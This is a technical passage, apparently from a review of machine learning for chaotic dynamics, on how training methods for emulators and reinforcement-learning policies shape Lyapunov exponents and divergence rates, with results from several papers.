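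*Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Hess, Götz and Durstewitz, 2026) solved this by adding generalised forcing. With σ = 1.25 and α = 0.3, each step multiplies distances by at most 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875, so the network contracts during training even if the system it imitates is chaotic. The proof assumes that the network has no more state variables than the data, though the method also worked with more. With enough forcing, two rounds were sufficient, and the second only confirmed the result of the first.

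The largest speed-up was 870-fold, for a network with four state variables and sequences of 32,768 steps. In a larger experiment, training took about 10 minutes, compared with an estimated 34 hours for the sequential method.

Training on longer sequences improved the emulators when the data contained slow changes. One test system had a cycle of 15,000 steps, and another, a simulated nerve cell, paused for more than 10,000 steps between bursts of activity. Each weight update used the same amount of data regardless of sequence length, so the improvement came from the length itself. The method is practical only for small networks, because doubling the number of state variables multiplies the work per round by eight.

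Some sequence models avoid exploding gradients by using a linear recurrence during training and taking the true previous observation as input at every step. They can also train in parallel, but their own errors don't feed back into their inputs until they run freely. On a simulated predator–prey system, the long-run mismatch was 15 for one such linear model, 34.5 for Mamba-2, a more elaborate model of this type, and 0.6 for the network trained with forcing.

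### Putting the exponents into the loss

Platt and colleagues put the long-run statistics directly into the objective:

a × ‖C_data − C_network‖² + b × forecast error

Here C is a list of Lyapunov exponents or the fractal dimension, and a and b are weights. The forecast error covers many steps and counts later errors less. They used reservoirs, whose recurrent weights stay random, and searched over a few overall settings, such as the scale of those weights and the strength of the input. The search generates random candidates and moves towards the better ones. It needs no derivatives, so exploding gradients do not affect it, but it would be impractical for adjusting thousands of individual weights.

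Their first system was a ten-variable version of Lorenz 96, a simple model of weather around a circle of latitude, with three positive exponents. Without the extra term, forecasts stayed accurate for about 2 Lyapunov times on average. Supplying the largest exponent raised this to about 4, and adding the smaller exponents did not improve it further. Because errors grow by a factor of e in each Lyapunov time, the improvement is equivalent to making the initial error about 7 times smaller. The emulators also reproduced the attractor after their forecasts had diverged from the true trajectory. Supplying only the fractal dimension helped almost as much.

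The second system was an atmospheric model with 20 variables. With limited data and no exponent in the loss, the reservoir's largest exponent was 0.14, compared with a true value of about 0.01. Including the true value in the loss extended the average accurate forecast from a few days to several weeks. A larger reservoir trained on twice as much data made forecasts months ahead without this loss term, so the term seems to be most useful when data are scarce.

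### Matching the long-run distribution

Another option is to match the distribution of states and hope that the Lyapunov exponents will then match too. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Training neural operators to preserve invariant measures of chaotic attractors*, trained one network to imitate Lorenz 96 at many strengths of external forcing. They added one of two terms to the ordinary forecast error.

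The optimal-transport term uses expert-chosen statistics, such as each variable's value and rate of change, and measures how far the emulator's values would have to move to match the distribution in the data. The contrastive term does not need expert-chosen statistics. A second network first learns to tell whether two stretches of data come from the same trajectory, and the emulator is then trained to produce stretches that this network represents in the same way as the real ones.

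The table shows the median error in the largest exponent. The noise level is relative to the natural variation of the data.

| Noise level | Forecast error only | With optimal transport | With contrastive term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 0.170 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.440 | 0.084 | 0.064 |

Both terms made the distribution more accurate at every noise level, but they made the exponent less accurate at the lowest one. This is possible because the distribution does not determine the exponent. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos in space and time, the optimal-transport term more than halved the error in the distribution but only reduced the error in the exponent from 0.101 to 0.094.

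Matching long-run statistics has an advantage at high noise because measurement noise blurs the long-run distribution by a fixed amount, whereas its effect on a forecast grows exponentially. *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) keeps this advantage but removes the need to choose statistics by hand. A second network searches for the statistics that best distinguish the emulator's output from the data, and the emulator learns to match them.

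### Matching the Jacobians

If the emulator has the correct Jacobian at every state on the attractor, and its trajectories visit those states as often as the real ones do, its Lyapunov exponents are also correct. Park and colleagues therefore added the squared difference between the network's Jacobian and the true one to the loss, as in Sobolev training. The table compares training with and without this term on the Lorenz system.

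| Network | Error in all exponents, plain | Error in all exponents, with Jacobians | Distance between distributions, plain | Distance between distributions, with Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 9.70 | 0.012 | 18.97 | 0.68 |
| ResNet | 10.85 | 0.011 | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| Fourier neural operator | 22.16 | 0.051 | 10.54 | 1.31 |

The plain networks predicted the state's rate of change about as accurately as the others, so the Jacobians account for most of the difference. Park and colleagues explain the Jacobians' effect with shadowing theory. For an idealised class of chaotic systems, if two maps are close in both value and Jacobian everywhere, every trajectory of one stays near some trajectory of the other forever, which closeness in value alone does not guarantee.

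Jacobians at the training states still leave the network free to bend in the wrong way between them. Kang and colleagues compare the Jacobians at randomly displaced states instead. The calculation that turned input noise into a Jacobian penalty applies here one derivative higher. For small displacements of standard deviation η, the expected loss is approximately

(error in the Jacobian)² + η² × (error in the second derivatives)²

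plus a term that fades as the Jacobian error shrinks. The method needs no second derivatives of the true system. For a system with 396 variables, a Jacobian has about 157,000 entries, while the table of all second derivatives has 62 million.

The emulators of the Lorenz system were trained on single steps. The curvature column gives the average size of the second derivatives, which is 2 everywhere in the true system.

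| What the loss matches, besides the recorded states | Error in largest exponent | Distance between distributions | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories from displaced states | 0.045 | 1.05 | 6.76 |
| Jacobians | 0.0091 | 1.20 | 3.43 |
| Jacobians and second derivatives | 0.0027 | 1.00 | 2.01 |
| Trajectories and Jacobians from displaced states | 0.00096 | 0.93 | 2.06 |

An emulator trained on the recorded states alone left the attractor altogether. It also had a much larger one-step error than the best emulator, so its failure is weaker evidence about one-step training than Park and colleagues' result is.

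The smallest error in the table is about 0.1% of the true rate, which is less than the gap between the reference value that Kang and colleagues computed (0.9041) and the published value (0.9056). Training can therefore match a positive divergence rate very closely, even though the rate never appears in this loss. Each comparison covers a single step, so the gradient contains no long product of Jacobians that could explode.

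The method with displaced Jacobians was also reliable, never producing wildly wrong exponents in 5,000 test runs. Emulators that matched second derivatives directly sometimes did so in four of five repetitions of the training. However, the method requires a simulator that can start from any state and supply its Jacobian. Weather centres often have such simulators, but someone with only a recording of the system does not.

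*Watch your neighbors* (Ko, Giraldo and Lee, 2026) extracts similar information from recordings. For each recorded state, the method finds nearby recorded states and tracks where they go in the data. The emulator's derivatives predict where the same neighbours should go, and the loss compares the predicted and recorded clouds of points. Noise obscures the motion of the closest neighbours, so the method leaves out any within eight times the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is 10% of the data's standard deviation, this excludes every neighbour within 0.8 of the data's standard deviation. The remaining neighbours are no longer close, so the prediction also uses second derivatives.

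They tested three chaotic systems with three to six variables and 1%, 5% or 10% noise. The plain loss was competitive at 1% noise. At 10% noise on the Lorenz system, the model trained with it learned a passable rate of change but completely wrong Jacobians. The neighbourhood method gave more accurate Jacobians at every noise level than DySLIM, a 2024 method that matches the long-run distribution, but DySLIM reproduced the distribution slightly better. Ko and colleagues also report much better exponents with their method, though only on small systems where they could observe every variable.

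### When the estimated rate is the wrong target

The true exponent of a recorded system is unknown, and an estimate from short or noisy data may be wrong. The usual method is to find pairs of recorded states that are close together, plot the logarithm of their average distance over time and take the slope of the straight part. Noise distorts the start of the curve, and the curve flattens once the distance reaches the size of the attractor. With an attractor of size 1 and a divergence rate of 0.9, noise of 0.01 leaves at most 5.1 time units of usable growth, and noise of 0.1 leaves 2.6. Short recordings contain fewer close pairs, which shortens the straight part further.

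The harm from a wrong estimate of the exponent λ depends on the training method. If the estimate is 1.2 and the true value is 0.9, a loss containing (λ − 1.2)² penalizes a perfect emulator and pulls it away from the data. In sparse teacher forcing, the same error shortens the forcing interval from 0.77 to 0.58 time units, but the emulator still learns its divergence rate from the data. Mikhaeil and colleagues suggest trying several intervals around the estimate when it is uncertain. Generalised forcing and neighbourhood matching are unaffected because they do not use the exponent.

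Even an exact estimate of a system's largest Lyapunov exponent can be the wrong target if the emulator covers only part of the system. In the two-scale version of Lorenz 96, slow variables that represent large weather patterns interact with fast ones that change about ten times as quickly. The largest exponent of the full system probably reflects the fast variables, whose errors soon stop growing because the variables stay small. In an emulator of the slow variables alone, nearby trajectories should diverge more slowly than that exponent implies.

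How the data are prepared also affects the estimate. Before estimating the exponent of the Jena temperature record, Mikhaeil and colleagues removed trends and the yearly cycle and filtered out noise, and different choices could have given a different exponent.

The objection is weaker when the emulator replaces an existing simulator. Platt and colleagues point out that forecasters can estimate the largest exponent of a large model without noisy measurements, by running it with small perturbations and rescaling them as they grow. This method cannot be used for brain recordings because no simulator of the recorded brain exists.

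## Trained agents and the control of chaos

An agent, such as a robot controller, runs in a loop with its environment, whereas an emulator runs in a loop with its own predictions. At each step, the agent's policy, usually a neural network, computes an action from the current state, and the environment returns the next state. The divergence rate depends on both the policy and the environment, so a policy that responds smoothly to its input can still produce diverging behaviour.

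Suppose the environment follows s′ = 1.5s + a, where s is the state and a the action. The policy a = −0.2s has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.2, yet the loop multiplies every perturbation by 1.3 per step. The policy a = −1.5s is far more sensitive, and it removes any perturbation in one step. In general, the Jacobian of one step of the loop is

A + BK

where A and B hold the derivatives of the next state with respect to the state and the action, and K is the Jacobian of the policy. Jacobian penalties and Lipschitz constraints on the policy act on K alone. They do not determine the loop's rate, and a tight limit can stop the policy from stabilising its environment.

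### Small corrections to a chaotic system

Physicists found a way to control chaotic systems without redesigning them. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits. A system that started exactly on one would repeat it forever, but the orbits are unstable, so the system normally drifts away from them. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, proposed choosing the orbit with the best performance and waiting until the system passes close to it. A small change to one adjustable parameter then steers the next state onto a path that leads to the orbit. The controller repeats this at every step.

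The logistic map, x′ = rx(1 − x), shows how small the corrections can be. At r = 3.9 it is chaotic, with a fixed point at x = 0.7436 where the slope is −1.9. A deviation d from it becomes −1.9d after one step. Changing r by a small amount q adds about 0.19q to the next value, so q = 10d cancels the deviation almost exactly. If x is 0.003 too high, raising r by 0.03 for one step leaves a deviation of about −0.00006. Without the correction, the deviation would nearly double in size at each step.

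If the controller may change r by at most 0.05, it can act only when x is within 0.005 of the resting value. A chaotic trajectory may take on the order of a hundred steps to get that close. Ott and colleagues derived how the average wait grows as the permitted correction shrinks, and checked the result on the Hénon map, a chaotic map with two variables. For the parameters they used, their formula implies that halving the permitted correction makes the average wait about 2.3 times as long. Noise can also knock the system off the orbit, after which it wanders chaotically until it comes close again.

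The method needs no equations for the system, because the controller can estimate the orbit and its stability from past measurements. Later in 1990, other physicists used it on a laboratory system and switched between two orbits at will.

Under this kind of control, the underlying system stays chaotic, and the wandering resumes as soon as the corrections stop. Ott and colleagues consider this an advantage because a controller can make the same system serve several purposes by holding it on different orbits. They suggest building chaos into a system for that reason. They wanted to avoid a large and possibly costly alteration that completely changes the system's dynamics. Retraining a policy is such an alteration, but changing a network's weights costs much less than rebuilding a machine.

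### Walking policies that diverge

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the divergence rates of trained agents on seven simulated tasks, from the simplest (moving a point and balancing a pole on a cart) to the hardest (moving a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah"). They displaced the starting state by 0.0001 and followed the perturbations for 1,000 steps, rescaling them along the way. They compared the training algorithms SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3.

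An agent that took no action had a divergence rate of zero on every task, so the policies caused the divergence. SAC and TD3 produced negative rates on the three simplest tasks, while Dreamer V3 produced slightly positive ones. All three algorithms produced positive rates on the walker and cheetah tasks. For a walking policy trained with SAC, changing the torso angle by 0.0005 degrees visibly changed the motion after about 50 steps. Some perturbed runs earned much less reward than others, although the policy performed well on average.

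To reduce the divergence, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3. This algorithm learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on imagined futures of 15 steps. The model and the policy are both random, so repeated predictions from the same state differ. The penalty is

the sum over the 15 steps of (variance of the predicted states + variance of the model's internal states)

computed from three imagined futures. This avoids the long products of Jacobians that a loss on the exponent itself requires.

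The variance is a rough stand-in for the rate. Suppose each step adds independent noise to one variable and multiplies the existing deviation by e^λ, where λ is the rate. After 15 steps, the variance is about 320 times that of a single step's noise if λ is 0.16, 15 times if λ is 0, and 5 times if λ is −0.1. A lower rate reduces the penalty, but halving the size of the noise also cuts the variance to a quarter, whatever the rate. A policy can therefore also reduce the penalty by acting less randomly or by staying where the model's predictions are more certain.

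The table compares Dreamer V3 with and without the penalty. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the highest possible reward is 1,000.

| Task | Reward, plain | Reward, with penalty | Rate, plain | Rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 869.5 | 880.5 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Balancing a pole | 978.6 | 970.5 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Swinging up a pole | 781.4 | 866.4 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
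| Walker, standing | 973.0 | 961.6 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker, walking | 948.6 | 950.7 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Walker, running | 646.3 | 698.4 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah, running | 737.7 | 675.2 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

The rate fell on six tasks and rose on one, with little loss of reward in most cases. Only the point mass ended with a negative rate. On the walking task, the rate fell from 0.161 to 0.141, a modest improvement in practice because a perturbation of 0.0001 still grows to 1 in about 65 steps, up from 57.

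Young and Pugeault then added random noise to every observation. The penalised policies earned clearly more reward on four of six tasks and about the same on the other two. However, the gains did not correspond to the changes in the rate. The standing walker's rate fell by far the most, but it gained no reward, though its movements under noise became more consistent. The policy for swinging up a pole gained reward although its rate had risen. The penalty may therefore help for another reason, such as favouring states where the outcome of an action is predictable. The penalty also has no target value. It always favours less variance, and the final rate depends on how much reward the policy would lose by reducing it further.

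### Following a chosen trajectory

*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) traces much of the chaos to rewards that leave part of the motion unspecified. The reward for a walking humanoid depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the agent has little incentive to control the arms, and small differences in their motion can grow until the robot falls.

GIFT works on a finished policy. It runs the policy from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps and keeps the trajectory with the highest total reward. Training then continues with a new reward that ignores the original task. At each step, the program finds the point on the saved trajectory closest to the current observation and takes the point after it as the target. If the next observation is at distance d from the target, the reward is

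1 / (5.67d² + 1)

which is 1 at the target, 0.5 at a distance of 0.42 and 0.15 at a distance of 1. The distance covers every observed variable, so no observed part of the motion is free to drift.

The target is a trajectory the system can already follow, as in the method of Ott and colleagues. But GIFT changes the weights permanently, and the policy can use its full range of actions.

Across six walker and humanoid tasks, fine-tuning reduced the perturbation growth rates of policies trained with SAC from 0.043–0.206 to 0.0034–0.0106. For the walking humanoid, the rate fell from 0.192 to 0.0034. A perturbation of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 48 steps at the first rate, but only to about 0.003 in 1,000 steps at the second. Fine-tuning also raised the reward on the humanoid tasks by 9% on average, because the robot fell over less often.

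The evidence from PPO, another training algorithm, is weaker. Young and Pugeault report that GIFT reduced the rates by about a factor of ten for both algorithms, but most of the PPO rates fell by much less, and the rate for the walker's walking task rose from 0.046 to 0.053. PPO never learned the humanoid tasks, where its rewards were below 100 out of 1,000, so its low rates there are little evidence about stable walking.

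GIFT has other limitations. The best trajectory may pass through states that are hard to control, and a robot that starts far from it may not converge to it. Variables that the agent cannot observe stay unconstrained. The largest Lyapunov exponent of a walking robot may also be unable to fall below zero. If the policy does not observe how far the robot has travelled, moving the robot one centimetre forward on a flat floor changes nothing else, so this perturbation neither grows nor shrinks.

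### The discount factor as an upper limit

A policy's training objective offers a possible limit for the rate. Reinforcement learning maximises the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and 0.99 is a common choice. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) studied when the discounted sum of rewards changes smoothly with the policy's weights.

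Their argument starts with two trajectories that begin a distance δ apart and separate as δe^(λt). If each reward changes by at most K per unit of distance, the two returns differ by at most

Kδ (1 + γe^λ + (γe^λ)² + …)

This sum is finite when γe^λ is below 1, which means that

λ < −ln γ

For γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01005. Below it, a small change in the starting state changes the return by at most a proportional amount. The same threshold applies to changes in the policy's weights.

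Above the threshold, the theory guarantees only that a change of size δ alters the return by at most a constant times δ^α, where α = −ln γ / λ. For the rate of 0.161 that Young and Pugeault measured for walking, α is about 0.06, so making the change a million times smaller lowers the bound by only 58%. The return may have no gradient, because its graph as a function of the weights can be a fractal, jagged at every scale.

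One example from the literature has the state s′ = θs, cut off at −1 and 1, and a cost of |s| at each step. With θ = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, starting at exactly 0 gives a total cost of 0, but starting at 0.000001 gives about 49, because the state reaches 1 after 76 steps and stays there. With γ = 0.8, the threshold −ln γ rises to 0.22, above the state's growth rate of ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18, and the total cost from 0.000001 is only 0.000024. This system is not chaotic, but its unstable resting state is enough to make the return jump.

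Wang and colleagues also tested neural policies on simulated machines. They estimated smoothness by sampling weights around a point and measuring how the variance of the return shrinks as the samples are drawn closer together. For an inverted pendulum, the variance shrank almost exactly as it would for a smooth function. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated α at 0.43 with γ = 0.9. For a one-legged hopper, the return was nearly a straight line over short distances at γ = 0.8 but jagged at γ = 0.99.

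The theorem is weaker than Young and Pugeault's summary of it, which says that the return is smooth only if the rate is below the threshold. A reward that is the same in every state gives a smooth return however chaotic the motion is. If episodes end after a fixed number of steps and the environment is differentiable, the return also has a gradient, though it may be too large to be useful. With a rate of 0.16 and 1,000 steps, the bound on the slope is around e^150.

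The threshold could guide training only if the rate and the discount use the same unit of time, so the rate must be in natural logarithms per step at which the discount applies. At a rate of 2 per second, a policy that acts every 0.02 seconds has a rate of 0.04 per step, above the limit for γ = 0.99, and one that acts every 0.004 seconds has a rate of 0.008, below it. The robot's motion may be almost the same in both cases, but the second agent looks only a fifth as far ahead in seconds. Measured in steps, a perturbation should take longer to grow by a factor of e than the roughly 100 steps over which an agent with γ = 0.99 plans.

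Young and Pugeault (2024) measured their rates per environment step and trained with γ = 0.99, so their rates can be compared with the threshold. Only the point mass with the penalty has a rate below it, and all the walker policies have rates at least six times the threshold. Five of the six SAC policies fine-tuned with GIFT would meet the threshold for γ = 0.99, and the sixth would narrowly miss it.

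This gives a reason to prefer a rate λ below about 0.01, but it does not determine a specific value. The sum in the bound equals 1 / (1 − γe^λ), which for γ = 0.99 is 10 at a rate of −0.1, 100 at zero, 200 at 0.005 and about 20,000 at 0.010. A designer should therefore keep the rate well below the threshold, −ln γ. A suitable penalty would be max(0, λ − c), with c somewhat below the threshold, similar to the one that Kuehn and Wöhrer used for classifiers. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Young and Pugeault trained a policy this way. Lowering γ also raises the threshold without making the robot any more stable.

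### Smoothing the return instead

Another response to chaos is to make the training objective smoother without changing the rate. Wang and others showed in 2024 that a policy that adds randomness to its actions averages the return over nearby values, which smooths out its fine structure. The averaging can also change the objective so much that training fails. The smoothing disappears as the randomness shrinks towards zero, which often happens late in training.

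Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, argue for learning the whole distribution of possible returns instead of its average. Although single trajectories diverge, the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often stable. Rudd-Jones and colleagues compare distributions by optimal transport, as Jiang and colleagues did for emulators. If the distribution of next states changes by at most K_P per unit of change in the state, and γK_P is below 1, where γ is the discount factor, the distribution of returns also changes at a bounded rate. In their experiments, this approach gave better final returns on some chaotic control tasks.

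With γ = 0.99, the condition requires K_P to be below 1.0101, so the distribution of next states may hardly stretch in one step. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a chaotic system fails this condition if it is fully observed and has no randomness, and they rely on noise to meet it. But zero-mean noise added after the environment's response shifts along with that response, so the distance between the next-state distributions from two states is exactly the distance between their noiseless next states, and K_P does not fall. Noise lowers K_P only if the environment's response averages over it, for example when the noise enters through the action and the response is strongly curved.

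Their theorem also covers the average return, which is smooth whenever the distribution is. The claimed advantage therefore comes from a better-behaved training error, and the evidence for this is experimental. Wang and colleagues had already warned that this way of comparing distributions is too coarse to detect the fractal structure.

### Adjusting sensitivity neuron by neuron

Estimating the rate of a loop requires running it for a long time. Shibata's sensitivity adjustment learning instead uses the sensitivity of single neurons, which each neuron can compute for itself. For a tanh neuron with output o and weight vector w, it is

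(1 − o²) ‖w‖

A neuron with ‖w‖ = 2 and an output of 0.9 has a sensitivity of 0.38. Training can raise this value by lengthening the weight vector or by moving the output towards zero, where tanh is steeper. At an output of 0.7, the same weights give a sensitivity of 1.02. The update makes both changes and needs no backward pass through the network.

In the original version, Shibata adjusted each neuron's average sensitivity to 1. As this method trained a recurrent network from small random weights, the logarithm of the root mean square sensitivity matched the largest Lyapunov exponent until the exponent reached zero. The theory of random layers explains this agreement. With independent random weights, the mean squared sensitivity is the growth factor χ of Poole and colleagues, and half the logarithm of χ is the rate at which nearby states diverge.

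Ejima, Tokumaru and Shibata (2021), in *The Relation between Sensitivity and Maximum Lyapunov Exponent*, found a similar rule for networks whose loop passes through several layers. The logarithms of the layers' average sensitivities add up to roughly the exponent, again until the network becomes chaotic. For example, if two layers have average sensitivities of 1.25 and 0.8, the logarithms cancel and the predicted exponent is zero.

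These results suggest a way to set a rate of zero or below with little computation. A target sensitivity of 0.9 in a single recurrent layer should give a rate of about ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11, although the published tests concern a target of 1. The method can't be used to set a positive rate, because the match between sensitivity and rate ends at the onset of chaos. It also requires the weights to be nearly random, and training on a task can change that.

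Sensitivity adjustment also helped ordinary training. Combined with backpropagation, it prevented vanishing gradients in a feed-forward network with 300 layers and in a recurrent network bridging a gap of 300 steps. It worked much better than tuning the strength of the recurrent weights once at the start, because it continues as the weights change.

For agents, *Chaos-based reinforcement learning with TD3* proposed in 2024 to use the method to keep a network chaotic while training its recurrent weights. Shibata built a related idea into Dynamic RL, which keeps sensitivity above a minimum and otherwise adjusts it according to the agent's results. Shibata measured an exponent for the whole loop of network and environment every 100 episodes of the navigation task. The exponent rose at first, then gradually fell as the agent learned. Without the minimum, it dropped at the start, and when the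 recurrent weights no longer responded to the results, it did not fall later. Both parts of the method therefore worked as intended, but the exponent depended on the agent's experience, and Shibata did not choose its value in advance.

After 20,000 episodes, Shibata swapped the agent's two motor outputs. The exponent rose quickly, and the agent relearned the task faster than it had first learned it. An agent trained with random exploration noise and the same minimum sensitivity kept an exponent near zero and relearned the task more slowly than it had first learned it. Becoming more chaotic when its learned behavior fails may thus help an agent adapt.

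Dynamic RL also needed about an eighth as much computation to train the policy network, because it does not backpropagate through time. It again had the highest success rate in a second task, in which an agent pushed a slider to spin a wheel and received only brief signals from four sensors.

The disadvantage of Dynamic RL is instability. The number of steps the agent needed sometimes jumped unexpectedly, and two of the 40 navigation runs failed their tests for this reason. Because the chaos is part of the policy, it cannot be switched off after training the way random exploration noise can. In the navigation tests, Dynamic RL's agents took longer routes than agents trained with noise. Their outputs also tended to stay at the extreme values, which made fine control difficult.

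### Training a network out of chaos

The last approach starts with a chaotic recurrent network that becomes orderly as it learns. In *Taming the chaos gently*, Asabuki and Clopath (2025) looked for a learning rule that a brain could plausibly use. An earlier method, FORCE, also suppresses chaos, but it keeps the output close to the target throughout training by changing weights very fast, using information that a single connection would not have.

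Their network has two sets of recurrent connections. The fixed set, G, is strong enough to make the network chaotic. The trainable set, M, starts weak. If r is the list of the neurons' activities and z the network's output, training reduces

½ ‖Qz − Mr‖² − α (Gr · Mr)

where Q is a fixed random matrix that sends the output back to the neurons as a teaching signal. The first term makes the trainable connections predict this signal. The second rewards them for agreeing with the input from the fixed connections. A separate, standard rule trains the output weights to match the desired signal.

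Asabuki and Clopath attribute the suppression of chaos to this agreement. With α = 1, the largest Lyapunov exponent shifted further towards negative values than with α = 0, and the output was more accurate and varied less between runs. The loss is smallest when Mr = Qz + αGr, so the trainable connections add to the chaotic input instead of cancelling it, which may seem surprising. The stronger total input may suppress chaos by pushing the neurons towards the flat ends of tanh, where perturbations shrink.

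The network learned best when its fixed connections initially placed it just beyond the edge of chaos. Its activity varied too little with weaker connections and lost structure with stronger ones. Asabuki, who works at RIKEN, says in the institute's *Taming chaos in neural networks* (2025) that "there's a trade-off between richness and control".

Trained networks could hold three independent yes-or-no values, reproduce a time interval after a delay, and use 800 neurons to replay a short film with 22,080 colour values per frame. They also learned the Lorenz attractor. After training stopped, the output eventually departed from the true trajectory but kept tracing a similar attractor, as a chaotic emulator should. The rule therefore does not always remove chaos. The loss contains no target for the rate of divergence, and how much divergence remains depends largely on the signal the network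 has to produce.
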